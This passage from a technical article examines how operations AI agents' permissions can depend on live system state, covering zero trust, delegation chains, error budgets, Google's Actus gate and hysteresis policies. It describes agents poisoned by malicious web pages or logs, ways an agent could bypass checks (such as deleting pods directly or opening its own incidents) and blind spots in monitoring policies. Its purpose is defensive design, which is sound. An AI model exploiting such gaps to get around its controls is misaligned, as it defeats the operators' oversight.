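The trust algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or consider the requester's recent history. In NIST's example, a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so an algorithm that evaluates requests separately may not detect the increase, while one that uses history can raise an alert. NIST prefers using history where the infrastructure allows it, although evaluating each request alone can be faster.

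Checking history would also help with agents, because an agent that restarts the same service every five minutes may pass each check while never letting the service finish starting. But operations agents sometimes have good reasons to behave unusually. NIST suggests stricter checks for an accountant who opens the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. An agent responding to a rare outage at that hour could look just as suspicious, because it would be running commands it had never needed before.

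### How much of system state zero trust covers

All five inputs could be identical at 3 a.m. and at peak load, except for the time. The trust algorithm NIST describes could therefore approve the drain at peak load even if all its data were correct.

Zero trust's purpose explains the omission. NIST defines it as a way to make accurate access decisions while assuming that attackers are already in the network. Most of its inputs help establish whether the requester is genuine and its device is safe, but an operations agent that meets both conditions can still overload the shop at noon.

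Similarly, in the 2023 draft of NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, the context for a request includes the requester's identity and role, the health of the requesting device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user's behavior is consistent. An operations agent's owner, however, would mainly want to know about the health of the servers the agent is about to change, rather than the health of the device making the request.

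A company could still read system load into two of the basic principles in NIST's zero trust document. Under one, policy can include environmental attributes, and the examples (network location, time and reported attacks) end with "etc." Under the other, organizations should collect as much information as possible about the current state of their assets and network, and can use it as context for access requests. But the stated aim of collecting this information is better security, and the document discusses load only on the decision and enforcement points, which have to keep up with the traffic they check.

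The models of 2003 and 2004 thus covered system load more explicitly than the 2020 standard does. An organization that has adopted zero trust still has most of what it needs to base agent permissions on live system state, since it already sends requests through an enforcement point and evaluates policy outside the agent. It would have to connect the decision point to its load and incident data and write rules that use them.

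A system that bases agent permissions on live state would also have to check more often than zero trust strictly requires. NIST's zero trust guidance grants access per session and allows the evaluation behind it to have happened only "sometime recently". That may be good enough for a laptop's patch level, which changes over days, but it is a weak basis for allowing a drain when traffic can double in minutes.

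### Security state along a chain of agents

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, November 2026) extends zero trust in a different direction, to agents that delegate work to one another. Suppose an engineer asks coordinating agent A to fix a slow web shop. A gives the repair to agent B, and B asks agent C to drain a server group. If A has read a web page containing malicious instructions, the plan it handed down may be corrupt. B and C still hold valid credentials, so a system that checks only C's identity and permissions would allow the drain.

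Agent-ZTA separates what an agent has received through delegation from what it may do at the moment. Let *D* be the set of actions delegated to C along this particular chain, *M* the actions that the current containment mode of this branch of the work allows, and *K* the actions that policy allows given the reported condition of C and of the agents above it. C may then do

*E = D ∩ M ∩ K*

An action must be in all three sets to be allowed, so no change of state can give C more permissions than the chain delegated to it. Kuhn and colleagues' combination of roles and attribute rules has the same property.

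In Agent-ZTA, each agent's recorded condition is normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. The system uses "unavailable" when a required record is missing, out of date or impossible to verify, and by default refuses the action. A separate monitor has to detect and report problems, since Agent-ZTA deals only with their consequences for permissions.

The policy determines which agents' conditions affect which actions. In Khan and Syed's worked example, C can at first read and write a resource. After A is reported as degraded, C can still read but can no longer write, because only write access depends on A's condition under the example policy. In the web shop, C could still read metrics but could no longer drain servers. A report about an agent outside the chain doesn't change C's permissions.

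Warnings also travel upward. If C reads a poisoned log file, the system flags B's and A's work on that branch for a fresh check. It can also put the branch into "jail" mode, which might allow C to read approved diagnostic data but not to write, publish or delegate. If A is preparing a sales report on a separate branch, that work continues under its own permissions. Cutting off every connected agent would be simpler, but one bad log file could then halt all the company's automated work.

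Khan and Syed support the design with five formal properties and a few worked decisions, but they did not run it on real or simulated agents. The properties follow from the definitions if the policy, the delegation records and the enforcement point are trustworthy and agents can reach tools only through that point. They show that the rules are consistent, but not how many attacks the rules would stop, how much legitimate work they would block or how long a decision would take. Khan and Syed propose comparing the design with ordinary request-by-request checks, using the same tools and permissions for both.

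The Agent-ZTA paper acknowledges that other researchers had already proposed continuous and risk-adaptive authorization for agents, and that a general policy engine could apply the same restrictions if it were given the condition of the upstream agents. Whether Agent-ZTA does better than a well-configured engine of that kind is an open question. The design also can't stop an action already in progress, and if a report is late, C can still act until it arrives. Jail mode restricts what the system authorizes, but isolating the agent's program requires a separate sandbox.

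For operations agents, the larger gap in Agent-ZTA is one it shares with zero trust generally. The states it passes along the chain describe the agents' security, so three healthy agents could still drain a server group at peak load. The formal rule also checks the ordinary context of each request, and a load limit would fit there. The treatment of missing records would carry over too, because a load reading that is absent or ten minutes old shouldn't count as low. But Khan and Syed don't work through such a case.

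### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST was already considering software agents in its 2020 zero trust standard, mainly as administrators of security systems. It called their authentication an open issue. It warned that an attacker might trick an agent into using privileges the attacker lacked, and that agents might face weaker authentication than people, such as a simple key instead of a two-factor login.

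The February 2026 concept paper addresses the question for agents in general. Booth and colleagues plan to focus on agents inside organizations, where the owner can see and control both the agent and the systems it reaches, and to leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They suggest office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment as possible settings. The last is closest to operations work because deployment changes live systems. They intend to produce a practice guide with example systems that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

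Booth and colleagues propose to manage agents' rights and enforce authorization decisions "based on the identity of the AI agent". Most of the standards they list cover proving who an agent is, passing a user's authority to it, or creating and removing its accounts. They also plan to apply the zero trust standard, which would make access decisions depend on the condition of the requesting device and reports of attacks, but not necessarily on the target's load.

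Progress has been gradual. In mid-November, NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI). By then, NIST had published a summary of the responses to the concept paper and replaced fixed comment periods with rolling feedback. Surapani and colleagues count enforcement while an agent is running among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

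Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards on NIST's list, could take system state into account fairly directly. It represents users, resources and policies as a single connected graph and supports policy updates triggered by events, which Booth and colleagues give as one reason it suits agents. An administrator could in principle make the opening of an incident a trigger that removes the agent's permission to drain servers.

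## Measuring system state and turning it into a rule

To make an agent's permissions depend on system state, an operator needs readings that are still accurate at the time of each decision, and a rule for which readings permit which actions. Operations teams already have signals they could use: open incidents, change freezes, deployments in progress, spare capacity, error budgets and anomaly scores. Most of these were built for engineers, who can often tell when a reading makes no sense.

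### Incidents, freezes and deployments

An open incident is usually a record that an engineer creates after an alert, so it appears only once someone has noticed the problem and responded. Google's engineers typically aim to acknowledge an alert within five minutes, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026). Until the record exists, a rule against draining servers during an incident would still permit a drain. The record can also stay open after the incident is over if nobody closes it.

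An incident record shows that something is wrong, but not whether a particular action would help. Draining the web shop's group B would make things worse if groups A and C are failing, but it may be the right repair if group B is the one failing. A rule for routine maintenance should therefore usually block actions during an incident, while a rule for repairs might require one.

People also set change freezes, which software can read from a calendar. AWS offers one called Change Calendar. An administrator might use it to block changes during a marketing promotion, when demand will be high, or over a holiday, when few people are available to fix a failed change. The calendar can be open by default, with entries that block changes, or closed by default, with entries that permit them. If somebody forgets to add an entry, only a closed calendar will still block changes.

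Software can query the calendar at any time, and AWS's *Getting the state of a change calendar* also describes notifications of state changes. The decision point can therefore get the current setting almost immediately, but someone may have chosen that setting weeks ago. An open calendar will stay open even if traffic surges unexpectedly. AWS limits these queries to ten per second, so a decision point that handles many tool calls may have to reuse a recent answer.

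A calendar entry also has no effect on a procedure that never checks it. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* tells the author of a runbook, a scripted maintenance procedure, to add a step that stops the run unless the calendar is open. For an agent that chooses its own steps, this check makes more sense at the enforcement point.

Freezes can also make later releases riskier. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a long freeze, the changes build up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable once releases resume. The calendar would show releases as allowed during that risky period.

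A deployment in progress is easier to track because the release system can record when it starts and finishes. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas illustrate why this matters with the example of returning a program to its previous version, which is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration change. The record won't include changes that people make by hand outside the release system. A yes-or-no flag for whether a deployment is in progress also doesn't show how much has changed recently. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE*, Google's white paper on its operations agents, that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, going back to an older version can remove security patches along with the fault.

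### Spare capacity

Spare capacity is calculated from load metrics and a count of working servers. Each load reading is slightly out of date by the time the decision point uses it, and can be badly wrong if traffic is rising fast.

A count of working servers doesn't show whether they can handle more load. AWS has a service that moves traffic out of an availability zone, an isolated group of data centers, and lets customers practice doing so. AWS's *ARC zonal autoshift practice now supports on-demand runs and balanced capacity pre-checks* (2025) announced a check that runs before each practice. For groups of servers that grow and shrink automatically, AWS's *Capacity checks for practice runs* explains that the check tests whether the number of healthy servers across all zones meets the number the customer has set. If every server is healthy but busy, that test could pass even though the remaining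 zones can't carry the extra load.

AWS makes customers responsible for already having enough capacity in the remaining zones. It advises against relying on automatic scaling, which may take longer than usual during a real shift. A permission rule should likewise count only servers already running.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a service can have over a period and still meet its reliability target, or service level objective. If the web shop's target is 99.9 percent over 30 days and traffic is steady, the shop could be completely down for 43.2 minutes (0.1 percent of 43,200 minutes), or fail one request in ten for 7.2 hours, and just meet its target.

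In *Embracing Risk*, Google prefers to count successful requests instead of minutes of uptime, because some part of a global service is nearly always up. Under Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service with a 99.9 percent target that receives one million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors.

The burn rate is how fast a service uses its budget. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. In general,

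*share of budget used = burn rate × hours elapsed / 720*

so an hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 2 percent of the budget. For the web shop, that means 1.44 percent of requests are failing, and at that pace the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours.

Monitoring software calculates the burn rate over a recent time window, and the window's length determines how current the rate is. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerting an engineer when the rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. In its example, 15 percent of requests start failing, and the one-hour average takes about five minutes to cross the threshold. When the errors stop, the five-minute average falls back within five minutes, while the one-hour average would stay high for an hour. A permission rule with the same thresholds would have the same delays.

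The remaining budget changes more slowly and suits rules about whether to take risks at all. Under Thurgood's policy, a team whose service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all changes and releases, except for top-priority problems and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. He reports that changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. People used to apply such policies themselves. Google now describes the practice as moving toward automatic enforcement and alerts based on burn rate, according to ＠IT's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), a report on the second edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering.

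But a budget measures past failures, which may have little to do with the action an agent is proposing. After a perfect month, a shop has its full budget even at peak load, when a drain could cause an outage. If it was down for an hour three weeks ago, it has no budget left for a drain on a quiet night, when draining would be harmless. Thurgood's policy also exempts security fixes, so it would let the web shop's agent drain group B to install a security patch at any load. The shop would still need a separate capacity check.

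The count can also be wrong. Thurgood's policy allows for errors that use up budget without affecting any user, and for real failures that the count leaves out. It refers disagreements about the calculation to the chief technology officer, which is not much help when an agent needs an immediate answer at night.

Burn rates are least reliable when traffic is low. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9 percent target receives ten requests an hour, so a single failed request uses 13.9 percent of its monthly budget. Nights and weekends are often the best time for maintenance, but a burn-rate rule could block it because of one error. Google suggests adding artificial requests to get a steadier reading, but warns that these can succeed while real users see errors.

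Very strict targets cause the opposite problem. At 99.999 percent, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds. Many monitoring systems collect data less often than that, so a rule based on the budget would react too late.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how far current readings depart from normal ones. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, a shorter article with the same main title as the white paper, explains that a fixed threshold is hard to set when customers use a product in very different ways. Google therefore also feeds its readings to a model, such as its forecasting model TimesFM, and raises an alert when behavior departs from the usual pattern. The score can be nearly as current as the readings it uses, but it also depends on past behavior, which may no longer show what is normal.

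Readings can be unusual even when users are having no trouble. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that software can easily mistake a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure. If the web shop holds a successful sale, its anomaly score might rise while every order goes through. A false alert would waste an engineer's time, but a permission rule based on that score would also stop the agent from acting. Conversely, a fault that has been there for months may look normal.

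Google tries to fill part of this gap with Detectr, a system that groups customer complaints from support tickets, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Complaints are direct evidence that people are affected, although outsiders can post false ones.

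### Fixed conditions

The simplest rule compares a reading with a limit. Kubernetes has a widely available example called the disruption budget, which is unrelated to the error budget. Kubernetes runs an application as several identical copies, each in a unit called a pod, and the application's owner can set how many must stay available. To empty a machine for repairs, an administrator or program asks Kubernetes to evict the pods on it. Kubernetes allows each eviction only if enough healthy copies would remain:

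*allow if healthy copies − 1 ≥ required minimum*

In an example from Kubernetes' *Disruptions*, an application has five copies and needs at least four. When all five are healthy, Kubernetes allows one eviction. When only four are healthy, it allows none until a replacement is ready, regardless of who asks. Crashed copies also count against this limit, so one unplanned failure can leave no room for an eviction.

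According to Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction*, a server that refuses to evict a pod returns a code that means the request may succeed later, and the standard command for emptying a machine keeps retrying. An agent needs to recognize that the refusal is temporary, or it may treat it as a failure and look for another way to remove the pod.

It would find one easily, because deleting a pod directly bypasses the disruption budget, and so does deleting the whole deployment, the object that manages an application's copies. The budget also doesn't limit upgrades that replace the copies a few at a time, and Kubernetes always approves the eviction if the application has no budget. For evictions that stay stuck, the documentation suggests either pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly.

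The state check therefore depends on the identity check. An operator should give the agent a role that lets it request evictions but not delete pods, deployments, or the budget. Without those limits, the agent could bypass the rule.

The limit's effect also depends on how it defines a healthy copy and how it rounds percentages. According to Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application*, a copy is healthy if its status is "Ready", so a copy that is ready but slow would count in full. If the owner allows 30 percent of copies to be unavailable and the application has only one copy, Kubernetes rounds up and allows that copy to be taken down, which makes the whole application unavailable.

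Recorded state can be out of date even inside a single system. Red Hat's *Policy APIs* warns that the budget's recorded status "may trail the actual state of a system". To help, Kubernetes keeps a list of evictions that it has approved but that the budget's records do not yet reflect, as OKD's *poddisruptionbudget policy v1* describes. The list serves the same purpose as the web shop reducing its count of available groups as soon as it approves a drain.

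Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, which proposes a richer eviction system, says the disruption budget is enough for a basic application with several copies, but that evictions don't account for how particular applications work. The budget also doesn't account for load. If the web shop required two of its three server groups to stay available, the budget would allow the drain at peak load as well as at 3 a.m.

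### Scores

As the zero trust example showed, a score can let good readings outweigh a lack of capacity. Scores are more useful for actions whose effect is hard to calculate, such as restarting a service that many others depend on.

Suppose the web shop adds 30 risk points if a deployment is in progress, 30 if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 and 20 if readings look abnormal. Below 40 points, the agent may restart the service without asking. From 40 to 69 points, it has to ask a person first, and at 70 or above it may not restart the service. On a quiet night with one abnormal reading, the score is 20 and the agent can proceed. If a bad release then starts going out and failing requests push the burn rate above 14.4 while readings still look abnormal, the score rises to 80 and the agent may no longer restart the service.

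All 80 points come from one bad release. Adding them treats the signals as separate evidence, although one of them caused the other two. The shop could cap the combined points for related signals, or check the weights against what happened after past restarts. It would also need to decide whether the total should block every action equally, since undoing the release might fix the problem.

The action itself can affect the score. In the tool Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, each command has a label for its possible impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive, and the system flags high-risk commands for stricter review. A separate policy layer can set fixed rules, such as banning global restarts during peak traffic.

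### Capacity calculations

A capacity calculation, like the web shop's 70 percent rule, estimates whether the system would still be safe after the action. Take a larger shop with five server groups that can each handle 100 units of traffic. Its operator wants to keep the remaining groups at or below 80 percent of capacity, to leave room for surges. If the agent drains one group, the other four can handle 400 units, of which 320 are usable:

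*allow if load ≤ 0.8 × capacity left after the drain*

| Situation | Load | Usable capacity after the drain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate traffic | 300 | 320 | Allow |
| Heavy traffic | 380 | 320 | Refuse |
| Moderate traffic, one group already out | 300 | 240 | Refuse |

The heavy-traffic case shows why the rule has to account for the capacity left after the drain. Before the drain, a load of 380 uses 76 percent of the shop's 500 units, which is within the limit. Afterward, the same load would use 95 percent of the remaining capacity. A fixed condition on current load could therefore allow an action that a rule based on remaining capacity would block.

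The calculation needs to use the highest load expected during the job. If a drain takes two hours and traffic is likely to grow by 10 percent in that time, a load of 300 would become 330, which is too high. The simple formula also assumes that traffic spreads evenly over the remaining groups. If one of the four received 30 percent of a load of 300, it would carry 90 units, exceeding its limit of 80.

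*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar check for the network equipment in Microsoft's cloud. The system works out which services and customers an action could affect, whether there is enough redundancy to lose the device temporarily, and whether other ongoing operations could make the effect worse. It blocks actions whose possible damage exceeds a set level and passes them to a person.

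A drain suits this approach because its main effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic. It is much harder to predict what will happen if an agent changes a configuration file.

### Google's gate for operations agents

A Google white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues gives one of the fullest published accounts of an operations agent whose freedom to act depends on system state. Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper to May 28, 2026. The white paper describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses repairs, and Actus, a gate between that agent and Google's live systems. It also calls Actus the Actuation Agent, but describes its safety checks as deterministic, so they don't depend on a language model's judgment.

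Google bases its risk assessment on current deployments, the status of the error budget, active incidents and the time of day. For example, draining a cell (a unit of Google's computing capacity) may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional traffic peak, which is similar to the web shop's problem.

When AI Operator has chosen a repair, it sends Actus a request instead of running a command itself. Actus fills in the details, turns the request into a specific plan and runs several checks before anything changes:

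- A dry run predicts what the plan would do and how much of the system it would affect. Google requires any tool intended for agents to support this, which extends prediction to actions more complicated than a drain.
- Actus confirms that the action targets an open incident, so the agent has to have a recorded problem to fix.
- It looks for other actions already under way that might conflict.
- For a drain, it verifies that enough capacity is available and enforces limits on how often such actions can happen across Google.

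The result also depends on how much autonomy the agent has requested. Google uses a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent can manage a whole incident. At level 2, the agent prepares a repair and a person approves it. At level 3, the agent can act alone in specific, well-defined situations. AI Operator currently works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

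If the agent asks to act at level 3 and Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in the live system, Actus automatically lowers the request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. The agent's identity and proposed repair stay the same, but it can no longer carry out the repair alone. Google also has a broader process for moving agents between levels as they build a record.

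Actus checks whether each repair worked. Engineers can also use what Google calls "Red Button" controls to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or revoke level 3 permissions everywhere during a severe outage. Without level 3 permissions, agents could still investigate and propose repairs.

Google's design uses all three kinds of rule. The open incident is a fixed condition, the risk score combines signals, and the drain check is a capacity calculation. But the white paper does not give the weights, the thresholds or a definition of an abnormal state. The definition matters because Actus lets the agent act only when an incident is open, yet active incidents also feed into the risk assessment. If every incident counted as an abnormal state, level 3 repairs would never happen. Presumably Google distinguishes the fault under repair from wider problems, but it doesn't explain how.

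The incident requirement would also be weaker if AI Operator could open incidents on its own, because it could then create the justification for its own action. The white paper doesn't say whether it can.

These state checks do not replace agent identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have its own strongly authenticated identity, separate from any person's, and to receive only the access it needs, when it needs it. An agent must not use its developer's standing credentials or take actions reserved for people. Malesevic and Heiser also want every agent to have a strong identity with assigned roles and permissions. But the capacity check for a drain applies equally to people and agents, because the remaining servers would carry the same load either way.

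### What Google has measured

The white paper's performance figures are for tools that mainly help engineers investigate. One tool suggests a likely cause and next steps when an incident begins. Google compared incidents with and without such suggestions and found that they cut the average time to stop the harm by 10 percent. Another tool gathers relevant evidence on a single screen, and Google reports a reduction of about 44 percent for the incidents it supports.

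Neither figure measures how well the gate works. Google says AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents but does not give its success rate. It also does not report how often Actus reduced a level 3 request to level 2, how many harmful actions its checks stopped, or how many useful repairs they delayed. The January article by Carlesso and Medrano Llamas does not provide this evidence either, because its outage is simulated and an engineer has to confirm each change.

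Malik reports that Microsoft's autonomous repair system resolved over 90 percent of incidents of well-understood types without human help. It took unnecessary action in less than 5 percent of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. These results are encouraging. The system checks redundancy and other work in progress before it acts, but it also classifies actions by risk, limits how many devices it can touch at once and reverses repairs that fail. Malik does not test it without the state checks, so it's unclear from these figures how much those checks contributed.

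## Reducing permissions and giving them back

Conditions can change many times while an agent is working, so an operator has to decide how the agent's permissions should change with them. One approach is to sort the permissions into levels. The web shop might let its operations agent read metrics at level 0, add capacity at level 1, restart machines at level 2 and drain server groups at level 3, with each level including the permissions of those below it. Contraction moves the agent to a lower level when conditions worsen, and restoration moves it back up afterwards. Google's gate does something similar when it sends a risky request to an engineer instead of letting the agent act alone.

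### Why a single threshold makes permissions flicker

The simplest policy uses the same threshold in both directions. The web shop permits a drain while the remaining groups would stay below 70 percent of capacity. On a morning when that figure hovers around 70, the agent can gain and lose the permission from one minute to the next:

| Minute | Load on remaining groups after a drain | One threshold (70) | Two thresholds (70 and 60) |
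|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | 71% | Deny | Deny |
| 3 | 69% | Allow | Deny |
| 4 | 72% | Deny | Deny |
| 5 | 66% | Allow | Deny |
| 6 | 59% | Allow | Allow |

With one threshold, the permission changes four times in six minutes. The agent might start emptying group B in minute 3, have to stop in minute 4 and start again in minute 5. Each attempt shifts customers' traffic between groups and achieves nothing.

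A badly chosen reading can cause flicker even when traffic is steady. Suppose the rule uses current load instead, and permits drains while each group in service runs below 70 percent. With three groups at 60 percent, the agent drains one and the other two rise to 90. The agent then loses its permission and returns the group to service. Load falls back to 60 percent, and the cycle can start again.

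### Hysteresis

In the table's last column, the agent loses the permission at 70 percent and regains it only below 60. This is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for rising and falling readings, so the result depends on earlier readings as well as the current one. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, might turn the heating on below 18 and off above 22.

The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than both the ordinary noise in the readings and the effect of the agent's own action. In the steady-traffic example, a drain moves the reading from 60 to 90, so a rule that restored the permission below 65 would produce the same cycle. The shop's usual rule avoids this because it calculates what the load would be after a drain, so it would have blocked the first one.

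*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that an agent should reverse an earlier decision only if the reversal improves the result by a set minimum. It warns that operators must avoid too much hysteresis as well as too little, because a correction that comes too late can sustain or even amplify an oscillation.

Software for managing servers already responds quickly to rising load and slowly to falling load. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a program that checks load every 15 seconds by default and adjusts how many copies of an application are running. It ignores deviations of up to 10 percent from the target load. When load rises further, it adds copies immediately. Before removing any, it uses the highest number it calculated over the past five minutes. Running extra copies for five minutes costs some money, but running too few can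 cause an outage. An operator can apply the same reasoning to permissions by withdrawing them quickly and restoring them slowly.

A system needs separate thresholds for removing and restoring a permission, even if its trust score falls faster than it rises. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a trust score in which failed checks can count for more than passed ones. The system recalculates every permission at each step against a fixed threshold. If failures count triple, the score of an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. Because the score still moves a little as checks pass and fail, this agent could repeatedly gain and lose any permission with a threshold near 0.75.

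Another way to prevent flicker is to set minimum waiting times. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes this for tools that AI agents use to manage mobile phone networks. In its example, a tool starts with a score of 100 and is monitored more closely when the score falls below 70. If the score keeps falling, the tool can no longer make changes, but by default this happens only after 24 hours of monitoring. After at least four more hours, it can lose all access. To leave the restricted state, the tool needs both a better score and an operator's approval.

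These waiting times keep a brief fault during maintenance from triggering a restriction, but they apply however bad the fault is. A score that falls from 80 to 20 moves a trusted tool down by only one state, so a tool that has become dangerous could go on making changes for a day unless an operator changed the policy. The operator can shorten the wait, and an agent that drains servers would need a much shorter one.

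### Cutting at once and restoring slowly

The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) takes the opposite approach and has no waiting time on the way down. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured how it behaves. The policy combines three inputs, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

*readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk*

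Trust and stability describe the agent's condition, and risk describes the context in which it is working. The boundaries 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six bands, which correspond to permission levels 0 to 5. At each interval, the policy applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent drops immediately to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already lower.
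2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, the policy counts one good reading. After three in a row, the agent rises by one level and the count restarts.
3. Otherwise the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.70 and risk of 0.20 has a readiness of 0.35 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.52, which puts it at level 3. If trust then falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.50 and risk rises to 0.70, readiness drops to 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.21. Because this drop of 0.31 is more than 0.10, the agent falls straight to level 1.

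Now suppose all three inputs return to their original values, bringing readiness back to 0.52. The top of the level 1 band is 0.35, so the agent needs three readings of at least 0.40 and reaches level 2 after the third. It then stays there, because reaching level 3 requires 0.55. Before the incident, the same readiness was enough for level 3. Because of this hysteresis, nobody can work out an agent's permissions from current conditions alone. Shihab and colleagues found that at a readiness of 0.536, the agent could be at any level from 0 to 3, depending on its history.

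The policy was tested on 100 simulated traces, each a sequence of 100 intervals of trust, stability and risk values. Conditions worsened suddenly at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. For comparison, a symmetric policy required three consecutive readings before moving one level in either direction. The simulation involved no AI agent, and the levels had no permissions attached, so a "restriction" in these results is only a drop in level.

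TRAP restricted permissions in the same interval as the drop on every trace. The symmetric policy took 2.00 intervals longer because it had to wait for its third bad reading. TRAP raised the permission level an average of 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric policy.

The recovery figures measure the time until an agent's permission level first rises, not until it returns to its original level. Both policies use the same rule for raising a level, so TRAP can raise it sooner only by starting from a lower level, where less readiness is required. An agent at level 1 needs a readiness of 0.40 to move up, while one at level 2 needs 0.55. Of the 99 traces where both policies raised the level, TRAP did so earlier on 34 and at the same time on the other 65. Its faster recovery therefore seems to come from having reduced permissions further.

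TRAP also made a somewhat larger share of its permission increases while trust was still low. After recovery began, an average of 55.5 percent of its increases came while trust was below 0.60, compared with 48.0 percent for the symmetric policy. An operator can slow restoration by requiring more evidence. When Shihab and colleagues required four good readings instead of three, the average time to the first increase rose from 10.72 to 11.74 intervals.

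### When conditions worsen slowly

Shihab and colleagues then kept the total decline the same but spread it over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. TRAP restricted on only 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 intervals, and on none when it took 10 or 20.

To measure the consequences, they counted how many of the 20 intervals of worsened conditions an agent spent with excess permission, meaning a level higher than its current readiness supported:

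| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric policy | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP was by far the best of the three when readiness dropped suddenly, but about as good as having no policy when it dropped gradually. For declines over 10 and 20 intervals, TRAP did no better on any trace than leaving the level unchanged, and it did worse on five traces because it had raised the level just before conditions began to worsen. The figures are lower for the longest decline only because readiness took longer to drop below the level the agent held.

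This failure follows from the rules. Only the first one can lower a level, and it depends on how much readiness has changed since the last reading, not on how low it is. In the worked case, readiness fell by 0.31 in one step. If it had fallen by the same amount in five equal steps of 0.062, no step would have exceeded 0.10 and the agent would have stayed at level 3, even if readiness then remained at 0.21 indefinitely. The four traces that did trigger a restriction each happened to contain a single step larger than 0.10.

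More frequent measurement makes the problem worse. If the decision point takes a reading every five minutes, a decline over five minutes shows up as one drop of 0.31, and the policy restricts permissions. If it takes a reading every minute, the same decline shows up as five smaller drops, each too small to trigger the policy. An operator who upgrades the monitoring could therefore weaken the protection without changing the policy.

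Gradual change is also common in operations. Traffic at the web shop builds up over several hours every morning, memory leaks slowly use up a server's memory, and a new release may reach a few more customers at a time. A rule that reacts only to sudden drops could miss all of these.

### Adding an absolute floor

Heat detectors that respond to a rapid rise in temperature can similarly miss a slowly developing fire, so some also respond at a fixed temperature. TRAP could also set a minimum readiness for each level and lower the level whenever readiness is below that minimum, however slowly it declined.

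Suppose the floor lowers an agent to the matching level once readiness is more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current band. For the five-step decline, this gives:

| Reading | Readiness | Matching level | TRAP | TRAP with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.520 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.334 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

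With the floor, the agent has excess permission at only two of the five readings. It ends at level 1, as it did after the sudden drop. A sudden drop would still trigger an immediate cut under the original rule.

With the floor, a single bad reading could lower a level that takes at least three good readings to restore. The 0.05 margin prevents some unnecessary cuts, and requiring two low readings in a row would prevent more but slightly slow the response. Shihab and colleagues call a fallback of this kind an obvious candidate, but they haven't tested it.

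*GATE-DT* (Rajankar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that does have absolute minimums. The system controls agents that run an online retailer's stock, payments and orders. It scores six things, including the reliability of the data and signs of tampering. Each score has its own minimum, so a slow decline in any of them eventually blocks the agent's actions. Some problems, such as a failed identity check or an unresolved payment, block an action whatever the scores are.

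Each of GATE-DT's four levels also sets the agent's permissions. At the lowest level, the agent may do nothing on its own. At the second it may only give advice, at the third it may take approved low-risk actions, and at the top it may act alone within set limits. Cuts take effect immediately and can drop the agent straight to the lowest level, but permissions are restored one level at a time.

Rajankar and colleagues ran the system on an emulated retailer with faults, attacks and a surge in demand all at once. With GATE-DT, 1.9 percent of the actions the agent carried out were unsafe, compared with 8.8 percent for the same agent under conventional security controls. They then switched off one part at a time:

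| Version | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.9% |
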